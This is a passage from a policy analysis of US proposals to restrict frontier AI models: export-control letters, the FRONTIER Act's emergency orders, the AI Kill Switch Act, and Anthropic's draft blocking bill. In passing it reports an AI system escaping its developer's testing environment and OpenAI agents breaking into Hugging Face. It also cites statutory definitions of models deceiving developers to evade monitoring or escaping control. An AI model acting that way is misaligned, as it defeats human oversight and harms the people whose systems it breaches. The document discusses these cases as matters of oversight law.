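Commerce has used is-informed letters fairly regularly on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and these letters often come before broader, public restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. Given this record, the June letter looks to defenders like a first step towards a rule.

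In the best-known case, Nvidia disclosed in August 2022 that the government had told it to obtain a licence before selling its A100 and H100, then its most powerful AI chips, to China or Russia. The requirement took effect immediately. About six weeks later, BIS published the October 2022 controls, which set technical limits that any chip company could check its products against.

In April 2025, the government told Nvidia by letter that it also needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip the company had designed to stay within the published limits. The H20's fast memory made it useful for running AI models at scale. Defenders can fairly say that the letter closed a gap Nvidia had found in the rules. The case also shows how little protection those rules gave Nvidia, which had followed them and still lost its sales. The administration reversed course in July.

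Both chip letters concerned particular destinations, whereas the June letter covered every foreign person, a scope Just Security calls unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two powers Lutnick cited as section 4817(b)(1) of ECRA, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies, and the military-intelligence provision in section 744.22(b) of the EAR. The firm accepts that publicly reported facts support a finding of risk from foreign military intelligence, given the models' reported offensive abilities. But it knows of no precedent for using that risk to require a licence for all foreigners, whatever their country or purpose. The chip letters are therefore good evidence that BIS can act quickly against one company's product, but much weaker evidence that it can restrict a product for all foreigners.

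### Keeping the controls and publishing the criteria

Someone can accept the case for export controls and still object to imposing them by private letter. If BIS adopted Mayer Brown's suggestion of a published control under ECCN 0Y521, all developers would know which thresholds concern the government.

The EAR use the 0Y521 category for items that no existing entry covers. The "Y" is replaced by a letter for the type of item, so BIS would list software under 0D521 and technology under 0E521. With the agreement of the Departments of State and Defense, BIS can list an item because it gives the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage, or for foreign-policy reasons. BIS publishes a description of the item, and the licence requirement can take effect the same day. The entry lapses after a year unless BIS extends it or moves the item to a permanent entry. In January 2020,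 BIS used the category for software that trains neural networks to recognise objects in satellite images, and took public comments while the control was in force.

An entry for frontier models would be harder to write. The AI Diffusion Rule relied on the number of training operations, which does not measure a model's safeguards, and in June officials were worried about a weakness in the safeguards. An entry for that concern might combine a score on a test of cyberattack ability with a measure of how easily users can get around the model's refusals. The jailbreak scale that Anthropic is drafting with other companies could supply part of the second measure. BIS would also have to settle whether a foreign customer's use of a listed model is an export, a question the Remote Access Security Act is meant to resolve.

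BIS's interim final rule of November 2026 on remote access to chips is an example of published criteria. The licence requirement for data centres that serve companies from China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries starts above an aggregate total processing performance (TPP) of 12,000,000 (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

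A company can therefore work out its position in advance. Suppose a data centre in Finland rents 500 H100s to a firm from Shanghai. The total is 7.9 million, below the threshold. If the firm asks for 300 more, the total rises to about 12.6 million, and a supplier that knows about the plan needs a licence. The operator cannot avoid the requirement by putting the extra chips in a second building and connecting the two, because linked data centres count together under the rule.

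The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) will review licence applications case by case, and it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products. Data centres that already provide this much computing power to the companies concerned have 90 days to obtain a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid this second requirement if they meet reporting conditions.

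BIS can enforce a standard as soon as it publishes it and hear objections while the control is in force. This rule took effect on publication, and the public had 60 days to comment, until January 19, 2027. Preparation was much slower, and the rule came about 18 months after BIS promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, rather than by BIS itself.

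Chips are also easier to regulate this way than models. A chip's performance stays the same after it leaves the factory, but a developer can quickly change a model's safeguards, and an attacker can quickly find a new way around them. Reformers could answer that BIS only needs to publish the test and the passing score, and have CAISI repeat the test when a model changes. But without an agreed test, a published entry would give developers little more certainty than a letter.

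### What a second company could learn from the letter

The main objection to export control by letter is that it gives other developers no rule to follow. Four House members from both parties raised it in a June 18 letter to Lutnick, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked what "principled distinctions, if any" Commerce drew between advanced models, and whether it had evaluated all of them against the same standard. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to get the requirement lifted, who would decide, and whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that ECRA sets for identifying an emerging technology.

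A developer about to release a strong model could learn from the reported terms of the June letter that Commerce feared military-intelligence use by China or Russia. But those terms don't specify how capable a model has to be, or how serious a jailbreak, before Commerce acts, or whether fixing the flaw within a day would be enough. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of open rules that apply to everyone.

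Kessler replied that the standards are coming. In July he described the restrictions on Anthropic as a step towards objective, government-wide standards for reviewing frontier models (Swift, 2026, *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*). When asked whether the administration would establish public rules for the whole industry, he said, "I think that's going to happen." His reply is credible because BIS published general limits soon after the 2022 chip letters. It is also reasonable to say that the first case of a new danger will arrive before anyone has written a standard for it.

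But Kessler also told the same hearing that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", and he gave no date for the new rules. In 2022, chip companies waited about six weeks for published limits. Five months after the June letter, BIS published a rule that set detailed thresholds for renting out chips but none for access to models, and that deleted ECCN 4E091, the entry for model weights.

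## The case for a federal safety law with emergency orders

Supporters of a new statute think Congress should write the standard that BIS has not written. Rozenshtein's argument for a statute applies if Washington intends to decide when models can be available. Washington began doing so in June, when officials cut off two models and asked OpenAI to hold back a third.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on July 23 as H.R. 9925. Two more members of each party joined them, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill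 to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The bill would also give the government more power than an export letter does. The Commerce Secretary could stop an American company from offering a model to Americans, using it in its own offices, or continuing to train it. In return, the Secretary would have to make a finding defined in the bill, meet deadlines and, if the restriction lasted, defend it in court.

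The proposal predates the June order. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a discussion draft on June 4, eight days before Lutnick's letter. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls the July bill the core of that draft, without the sections on the workforce, cybersecurity and research. A statement in the July release from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan cites an AI system's escape from its developer's testing environment that week as "exactly the kind of incident that shouldn't stay behind closed doors".

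### Three tiers of developer

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and other substantial changes. It sorts developers into tiers by the total revenue and spending of each company and its affiliates over the preceding three years. Developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue and AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
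| --- | --- | --- |
| Frontier developer | No minimum | Publish a report on each new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; report on risks from internal use; register with the government |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and spending of at least $10 billion | Retain a licensed independent verification organisation (IVO) |

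A company must meet both financial tests to enter a higher tier. A laboratory that had raised large sums from investors and spent $3 billion on training, but had sold almost nothing, would therefore not have to publish a framework or undergo an audit. The government could still issue an emergency order against it, because that power covers every tier.

The Secretary of Commerce would appoint a new Under Secretary for AI Security to write the detailed rules. This official could raise the computing and financial thresholds but not lower them. If training gets cheaper and harmless models cross the thresholds, the official could then exempt them by raising the thresholds. But if developers learn to build dangerous models with fewer than 10^26 operations, neither the routine duties nor the emergency power would apply to those models.

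### Frameworks, audits and incident reports

A large developer would have to explain in its framework how it decides whether a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, how it tests for them, and how it uses the results when deciding whether to release the model or use it internally. The framework would also have to cover the security of the weights and incident response. The Under Secretary would set minimum requirements within 180 days of enactment, and developers would have to publish their frameworks within a year. A company that broke its published framework would be violating federal law and could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

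Each year, an auditor checks whether the company has followed its framework. The auditor and the company may not have a financial interest in each other, and the company may not make the auditor's fee depend on the result. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

Developers of every size have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Under Secretary. The bill lists four kinds:

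- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass
- loss of control of a model
- a model's deception of its developer to get around controls or monitoring, where this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and did not happen in a test designed to provoke it

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company would have to tell a law enforcement agency within 24 hours. Large developers would also send the Under Secretary a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from their own use of their models. State attorneys general could sign up to receive the reports and sue over violations, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the administration in power.

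### Independent verification organisations

An audit of this kind is of little use if the framework is weak. For the very large developers, the bill adds an assessor who judges whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough. The test is whether the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both, but the bill gives no method for comparing them. An assessor might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance that the same model helps someone make a pathogen, and two competent assessors could easily disagree. Under licensing, each applicant would propose its own benchmarks and methods, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they are adequate.

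The assessor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, the assessor reports to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time. The company has 14 days to describe how it will correct any weakness, and the assessor then has seven days to say whether the plan is sufficient. If new information undermines an earlier favourable report, the assessor must file a supplement within a week.

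Developers choose their own assessors, so an assessor may be tempted to go easy on a client. The bill tries to counter this with conflict-of-interest rules and by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an assessor's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected. An assessor can avoid revocation by showing that it had identified the problem and that the developer ignored its advice. Lawsuits are a much weaker threat, because victims of a catastrophe could sue a licensed assessor only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by "clear and convincing evidence".

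The assessors also link the routine duties to the emergency power, because an assessor that concludes a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary would then have the opinion of a specialist who had already worked inside the company, a better basis for a decision than a warning from an investor.

### The finding behind an emergency order

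The bill gives the emergency power to the Secretary of Commerce, whose office also issued the June letter. The Secretary must consult the Under Secretary but does not need that official's agreement.

To issue an emergency order, the Secretary must find that the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways. It could give help that is not publicly available with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon. It could, with no meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.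 Or it could evade the control of its developer or user.

The bill loosely defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and does not specify that the catastrophe itself must be close. Read literally, this definition already covers a model that has a foreseeable and material chance of helping with a deadly attack some years from now. A court might instead give "imminent" its everyday meaning and ask for evidence that harm is near, which would leave the Secretary with far less power. The bill's text does not settle which reading is correct.

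The Secretary must make the finding in writing and include the facts and the main reasons. If the Secretary has published methods for judging such risks, a technical assessment using those methods must accompany the finding. But the bill does not require the Secretary to publish any, and a Secretary who had published none could make the finding without a technical assessment.

An order must identify the developer and the model, describe the conduct that creates the risk, and state the Secretary's criteria for lifting it. It must also describe any corrective action by the developer that could remove the danger. An order could limit a model to certain users, or suspend it until a specified safeguard is working, rather than take it offline altogether. The Secretary must rescind an order once the stated criteria are met or the risk has passed, and has 14 days to answer a developer's request to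 do so.

Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, a suspension order covers modified versions of the model and any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by adjusting the weights slightly and releasing the result under a new name. The order also binds other people who know of it and act together with the developer, which could include a cloud company that hosts the model.

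### From a provisional order to a final one

Every emergency order begins as a provisional order, for which the Secretary needs only a preliminary determination. The Secretary normally has to warn the developer first and give it a chance to respond and fix the problem. If the danger is too urgent for that, the Secretary may act at once, but has to explain why in writing and promptly offer the developer a chance to fix the problem afterwards.

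A provisional order takes effect when the developer receives it and lasts at most 45 days. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The longest timetable looks like this:

| Day | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | The developer receives the provisional order, which takes effect |
| 3 | Deadline for sending Congress a copy and the preliminary basis |
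| 10 | Last day for the developer to request a hearing |
| 40 | Deadline for the Secretary's decision, if the developer waited until day 10 |
| 45 | The provisional order lapses unless a final order has replaced it |
| About 135 | A final order issued at the end of the provisional period lapses unless the Secretary renews it |

A developer can shorten the provisional order by requesting a hearing early. If it does so on day 1, the decision is due by day 31, and the order lapses seven days after the decision. The Secretary also has a strong reason to meet the deadline. Once a developer has requested a hearing, the Secretary cannot issue a final order without deciding the case, so the restriction ends if the Secretary delays past day 45. A second provisional order against the same conduct would require materially different facts.

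A final order requires the full written finding and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it any number of times, for up to 90 days each, but must make a new finding from current facts for every renewal. The Secretary must publish final orders and renewals, with redactions for trade secrets and security. The bill does not require the Secretary to publish a provisional order, although Congress would receive it within three days.

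### The hearing, the court and the penalties

At the hearing, the developer is entitled to all the information the Secretary relied on. The Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. The bill does not define that phrase, but it is plainly a lower standard than the clear and convincing evidence a victim would need against an assessor. An official chosen by the Secretary may run the hearing, so the first review takes place inside the department that issued the order.

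The developer cannot challenge a provisional order in court until it becomes final, unless it claims that the emergency power or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. A company could therefore lose 45 days of sales to a mistaken order. If the Secretary let the order lapse without making it final, no court would rule on whether the facts had justified it. The sponsors would presumably answer that judges should not have to decide an unfamiliar technical question overnight, and that a company with a good case can make it at the hearing. But the Secretary would control that hearing and would have the most to lose from admitting an error.

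Under the bill, a developer can challenge a final order only in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The court must set a schedule within 10 days and move as fast as possible, and the losing side can appeal to the D.C. Circuit. The order stays in force in the meantime unless the court suspends it. Judges may overturn or suspend an order only if it is arbitrary, capricious, an abuse of discretion or otherwise unlawful. This is the usual deferential test for agency decisions. Judges check whether the agency reasoned properly from the evidence and do not substitute their own view of the risk.

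Anyone who violates an emergency order faces a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. A wilful violation is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $1 million, up to 10 years in prison, or both. To contest a final order, the developer has to bring its own challenge; it cannot defy the order and then argue in its defense that the order was invalid.

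### The exclusivity clause

The bill makes its emergency procedure "the exclusive means by which any department, agency, officer, or employee" of the federal government may restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, to keep officials from avoiding these limits by using another law. The clause explicitly covers the President. Other laws cannot authorise such a restriction unless they expressly refer to this section. An action that breaks the rule is unenforceable, and the developer can go straight to the district court in Washington to stop it.

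The clause applies when imminent catastrophic risk is at least a substantial part of the reason for the restriction, so an agency could try to avoid the procedure by giving a different reason. The developer would then have to persuade a judge that the stated reason was a pretext, perhaps with little access to the government's internal discussions.

The clause might also apply to informal pressure, because it covers any action with the "purpose or effect" of limiting a model. In principle, a company could sue if officials urged it to delay a release because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But few companies seem likely to sue while they depend on the same officials' goodwill.

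### The Senate draft and the AI Kill Switch Act

Another proposal, a Senate draft by the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, combines a duty of care for developers with a government power to block a model and a right to challenge that decision in court. A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable precautions against harm it can foresee. It applies from the start, without an official's finding, which makes it useful against a danger that is growing slowly. But developers would know less in advance about what the law requires than they would with a list of required tests, because they often learn what was reasonable only after something has gone wrong.

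The AI Kill Switch Act, sponsored by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would give the decision to a different department, Homeland Security. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), the department could require emergency measures from companies whose AI systems might cause a catastrophe. It would consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence on these orders. Developers of the most advanced systems would also have to be able to slow down, suspend or shut down their models.

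The FRONTIER Act contains no such engineering duty and in effect assumes that a developer can carry out an order. That assumption is safe for a chatbot on the company's own servers, but less safe for a model that has copied itself elsewhere or that customers run on their own machines. The two bills would therefore complement each other technically but clash legally. If Congress passed both as they stand, the exclusivity clause would seem to block a Homeland Security order based on imminent catastrophic risk, unless the AI Kill Switch Act expressly referred to the FRONTIER Act's emergency section. Congress would have to choose one department or add that reference.

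### Objections from people who want a safety law

Fathom, a nonprofit organisation that promotes independent verification of AI, wants the government to have powers it can use before a catastrophe is imminent. Suppose an IVO assesses a company and reports that its safeguards against biological misuse are too weak, and the company responds with a plan the IVO considers inadequate. The company has met its reporting duties, and the bill sets no penalty for failing the assessment. The Under Secretary's rules might require a correction, but the bill leaves their content open. Otherwise, the government can ask for another assessment, or the Secretary can declare an imminent catastrophic risk.

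If courts read "imminent" literally, the Secretary could act in March and Fathom's objection would be much weaker. But if officials could use an emergency power whenever a risk exists, they would have something close to a general power to decide which models stay on the market, without the fuller procedure such a power deserves. A better law would give the Under Secretary explicit power to order a specific repair, with an ordinary right of appeal, and keep suspensions for real emergencies.

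Miranda Bogen, who leads AI governance work at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), has a related doubt about outside assessment. In Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026), she says that testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", and she cites the limits of outside checks in finance and aviation. A CDT paper she co-wrote also warns that the industry could capture its assessors, and that a focus on catastrophes may miss harms to civil rights. The Broadband Breakfast article also reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act. This support shows that at least one leading developer finds the bill acceptable, but it does little to ease worries about capture.

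In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects to the bill's limits on state law and says the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill does let any member of the public report a critical safety incident in confidence, so an employee presumably could too. But a company can break its framework without causing an incident, and the bill doesn't protect employees who report this.

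ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (August 2026) proposes that a regulator set binding safety standards that may never fall below the level already reached. The government could intervene in an emergency only when a threat had advanced beyond what those standards could handle, and a court would promptly review the intervention. Officials would need the emergency power less often because they could enforce the standards first. However, good standards are hard to write for a technology that changes every few months. The FRONTIER Act avoids part of that problem by letting companies and assessors propose their own methods, but it offers weaker guarantees.

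### Where the bills stand in December 2026

Congress has not enacted any of these proposals. In late November, the Baker McKenzie lawyer Tam wrote in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that the administration still largely favoured voluntary safeguards.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that after the November 3 midterm elections, Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House, against 173 for the Republicans, and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Sponsors of the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act will have to reintroduce them unless they pass before the current Congress ends in early January. The Senate draft will also lose the advantage of having Thune and Cruz in the majority.

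Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act for the new House. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to her changes. The new version would require more incident reports and add disclosure and audit duties for developers whose AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. It would also let states keep stricter laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Trahan released a section-by-section summary on November 19 but had not published the statutory text by the end of the month, so the July bill was still the only full version of her plan.

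On the same day, Representatives Sara Jacobs (D-California), Celeste Maloy (R-Utah) and Don Beyer (D-Virginia) published an outline of a second House plan, the SAFE AI Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, the act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, bring in outside checks, and let states set stronger rules. It would also add civil penalties and what Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority" against models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The word "immediate" suggests a stricter trigger than the FRONTIER Act's "present or impending" risk, though the sponsors had not settled the bill's wording. Beyer said they were still seeking advice from experts and working with the responsible committees.

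Other proposals go much further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports on a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently, and on the legislative outline Amodei published on November 30.

Beyer and Moran are two of the three chairs of a new House caucus on AI safety, which had more than two dozen members by December. Its members are likely supporters of both the SAFE AI Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. But committee leaders are lobbying against a proposed House panel on AI that might take work away from them. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes openings for bipartisan legislation but calls its scope and timing uncertain under a divided government. The law firm thinks Congress may act on AI chip exports before the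 new members arrive.

Even with every Democrat in favour, a safety bill would need four Republican votes to reach the 60 that most legislation requires in the Senate. If President Trump vetoed it, supporters would need a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override him. With all members voting, they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

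## The cases for a court order and for approval before release

The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model and defend the decision afterward. Anthropic has drafted a bill that would require the department to persuade a judge before suspending a model. Supporters of approval before release would instead keep a new model off the market until its developer has shown that it is safe.

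### Amodei's argument for a blocking power

In his essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published two days before the June letter, Amodei accepts much of the usual case against regulation. He agrees that regulators often lack the information to make good decisions, and that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them. He writes that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form AI's dangers would take or how to test for them. Anthropic therefore asked only for transparency laws, which it hoped would produce the evidence for better rules.

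He thinks that period ended with Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model that found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. He now wants rules modelled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Outside evaluators would test the most capable models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could worsen the other three. If the tests showed an unacceptable risk of any of these, the government could block the model.

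In its Advanced AI Framework, which accompanied the essay, Anthropic (2026) suggested ways to prevent political favouritism:

- An agency would have to sue a developer instead of punishing it directly. In an emergency, a temporary restriction could come first and lapse if a court did not uphold it in time.
- The agency could act only on listed violations, such as a missing evaluation, an unqualified evaluator, or an assessment that found a significant risk of catastrophe. It could not act on its own view of the risk.
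- The agency would hold equally capable models to the same standards, and developers could get a fast court review.

Anthropic offered these as options that lawmakers could combine. The second would do most to stop officials from punishing a company they dislike, because they could act only after a violation or an adverse assessment. But it would also keep the government from acting if an intelligence agency discovered a danger that the evaluators had missed.

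### The October draft

Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic had been showing congressional offices a draft bill. The company said the draft put its June framework into legislative form, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The framework covers developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Its computing threshold is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's.

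Under the draft, evaluators register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each developer and its models. The developer may pay them if the fee does not depend on the result. An evaluator that finds an imminent risk of a listed kind must tell Commerce within 72 hours of completing the assessment. Commerce can then ask a judge of the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to suspend the model, but cannot suspend it on its own authority.

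Commerce would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. In most accounts, the risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or a model's escape from its developer's control. Exame's *Proposta da Anthropic para regular IA vira alvo de críticas* (2026) adds automated research that worsens those risks as a fourth cause, which would match the June framework. It also reports that Commerce must explain why a milder measure would not be enough.

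*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) quotes the instructions to the judge, who decides every question "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators and must consider the harm an order would do to the developer, users and the public. If Commerce wins, the judge can suspend a model's development, its release or the developer's internal use of it.

Anthropic's draft uses the same casualty and damage figures as the FRONTIER Act, so the two bills differ mainly in procedure. If an evaluator reported that a model could help an amateur make a pathogen, the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary suspend the model that day. A judge who later reviewed a final order would ask only whether the decision was reasonable. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until Commerce had prepared its case and a judge had independently agreed with it.

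How far Anthropic's draft would limit export controls is unclear. CNA reports that it explicitly bars every other department, agency and officer from suspending a model. But Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, wrote on October 18 that the blocking procedure "doesn't replace the government's other national security authorities or export controls". The two statements are compatible, because BIS is part of Commerce. If Cimino is right, however, Commerce could avoid the draft's demanding court procedure by sending another is-informed letter, using the same power that took Anthropic's models offline in June. The FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause is meant to prevent this.

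### Criticism and replies

The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* points out that Anthropic would be subject to the law it drafted. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted in June that rivals would accuse the company of proposing strict rules to protect its dominance. In October, however, the critics mostly accused Anthropic of protecting itself with weak rules.

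The change since June gives them some support. In its summary *Policy on the AI Exponential* (Amodei's essay has the same title), Anthropic asked for a blocking power "beyond what exists in current law or in existing proposals in Congress". The June framework also suggested licensing evaluators, rating them, and assigning the best ones to developers at random. The October draft has no licensing and lets evaluators certify themselves.

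Hashim attributes the draft to a company that "has been targeted by a capricious executive branch". The company's motive does not make the draft's safeguards wrong. Raul (2026) argued in *Trump's Anthropic Ban Is Lawless. Congress Must Respond with a Law* that the Pentagon had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process by blacklisting it. He had signed a brief supporting the company, but any developer that quarrels with an administration faces the danger he described. A judge who does not have to defer to officials would protect Anthropic's competitors too.

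*Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces a more balanced verdict from Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI. Bullock called the draft "pretty reasonable" and said that other leading developers had done less. He judged it weaker than the FRONTIER Act mainly in its emergency power and in its authority to write detailed rules, which he called "almost nonexistent". He preferred its provisions on giving auditors access to information and employing them continuously. He conceded that someone who takes safety seriously might still want to limit both powers if they did not trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

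Bullock's objection to unlicensed evaluators is harder to answer. He expects them to compete by offering the least bothersome audits at the lowest price. A developer could still buy a rigorous audit, but the law also has to work for developers that don't want one. Hashim adds that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as safe. Since the draft would also override state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, only another act of Congress could tighten the rules.

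Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, argues that the draft would probably make it harder to stop a dangerous model than it is now. He reads one provision as preventing states and their courts from suspending a model to avert a catastrophe. Eight states have asked a court to stop OpenAI from testing advanced models until it has adequate safeguards, and the provision could rule out some such orders. Calvin also complains that the judge must weigh the harm from blocking a model but is not told to weigh the harm from leaving it in use. This second complaint seems weaker because Commerce could not win without proving an imminent catastrophe, so the judge would already be considering the danger.

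thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objects to the order of events. He wants the government to take a model down first and argue afterwards, under a formal procedure that the developer can quickly challenge in court. Cimino had compared the draft to the way courts deal with urgent workplace dangers. In those cases, thezvi notes, the Labor Secretary can get a temporary restraining order without first notifying the employer. A court procedure can therefore be fast if the law allows a judge to act on preliminary evidence. A rule that made Commerce disprove every milder alternative before getting even a temporary order would remove that advantage.

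He also criticises the damage threshold, citing the July incident in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He says the break-in would not have triggered anything, because it caused nothing close to 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. That slightly overstates the problem, because the draft's threshold is the risk of such harm, so Commerce could act before the harm occurred. According to Cimino, the draft also requires developers to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. But an incident that reveals a dangerous weakness without threatening immediate disaster would still not justify a suspension.

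Cimino defended the blocking power as a serious one that needs protection against abuse, but accepted that "the bar can't be so high that the power never gets used". He said that the thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to re-evaluate them. He promised to revise the limits on state law and to propose requirements for evaluators, including ways to stop developers from shopping for a lenient one. In November, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) described the October text as an early, private draft. Amodei's outline of November 30 is more recent, so the October text is not the company's latest position.

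David Sacks made the opposite criticism, warning that a lower threshold for frontier models could affect much of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups, according to *Anthropic перепишет часть законопроекта об ИИ после критики со стороны специалистов* (2026). This worry is exaggerated if the bill keeps the financial tests in the June framework, because a start-up that crossed the computing threshold would be exempt unless it also earned or spent hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The rules could still affect a well-funded newcomer that spent $1 billion on research before it had many customers.

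### Who has to prove what

Under a system of emergency orders or court orders, a developer may release its model unless the government finds a reason to intervene. If the evidence is unclear, the model normally stays on sale. Requiring approval before release shifts the burden to the developer, which has to show that the model is safe enough and cannot release it on unclear evidence.

| | Emergency order under the FRONTIER Act | Court order under Anthropic's draft | Approval before release |
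| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who must make the case | The Secretary, at a hearing after a provisional order | Commerce, before a judge | The developer, before an agency |
| The model's status while the case is pending | Suspended or restricted | Available | Unreleased |
| If the government does nothing | Available | Available | Unreleased |

Advocates of licensing usually take drug approval as their model. A pharmaceutical company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until it gives the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence from trials that the medicine is safe and effective. The company pays for the trials, since it will earn the profits and knows the product best. Approval comes before sale because buyers cannot judge the risk themselves and some injuries are permanent.

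The arguments for approval before release apply to frontier models to some extent. A developer can run far more tests on its own model than an agency can, but has little reason to look hard for results that would delay a launch. Requiring the developer to show that the model is safe before release gives it that reason. The requirement also protects a cautious company from losing customers to a rival that skips the tests, since neither can release a model without them. The people most at risk from a pathogen or an attack on a power grid may never have used the model, so they cannot protect themselves by choosing a safer one.

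Amodei's proposal would let the government block a model's release, but without a block the model could go on sale. His comparison with aircraft, however, suggests approval before release, because an aircraft cannot carry passengers until the regulator has certified it. In 2024 the Center for AI Policy went further than his proposal with model legislation that would have required permits for advanced AI. According to thezvi's *RTFB*, the group's plan included a new federal agency, monitoring of AI hardware, and emergency powers.

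Since then, lawmakers have mostly taken a milder approach. According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a consensus is emerging on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, as state laws in California, New York and Illinois do.

### Two bills that would act before release

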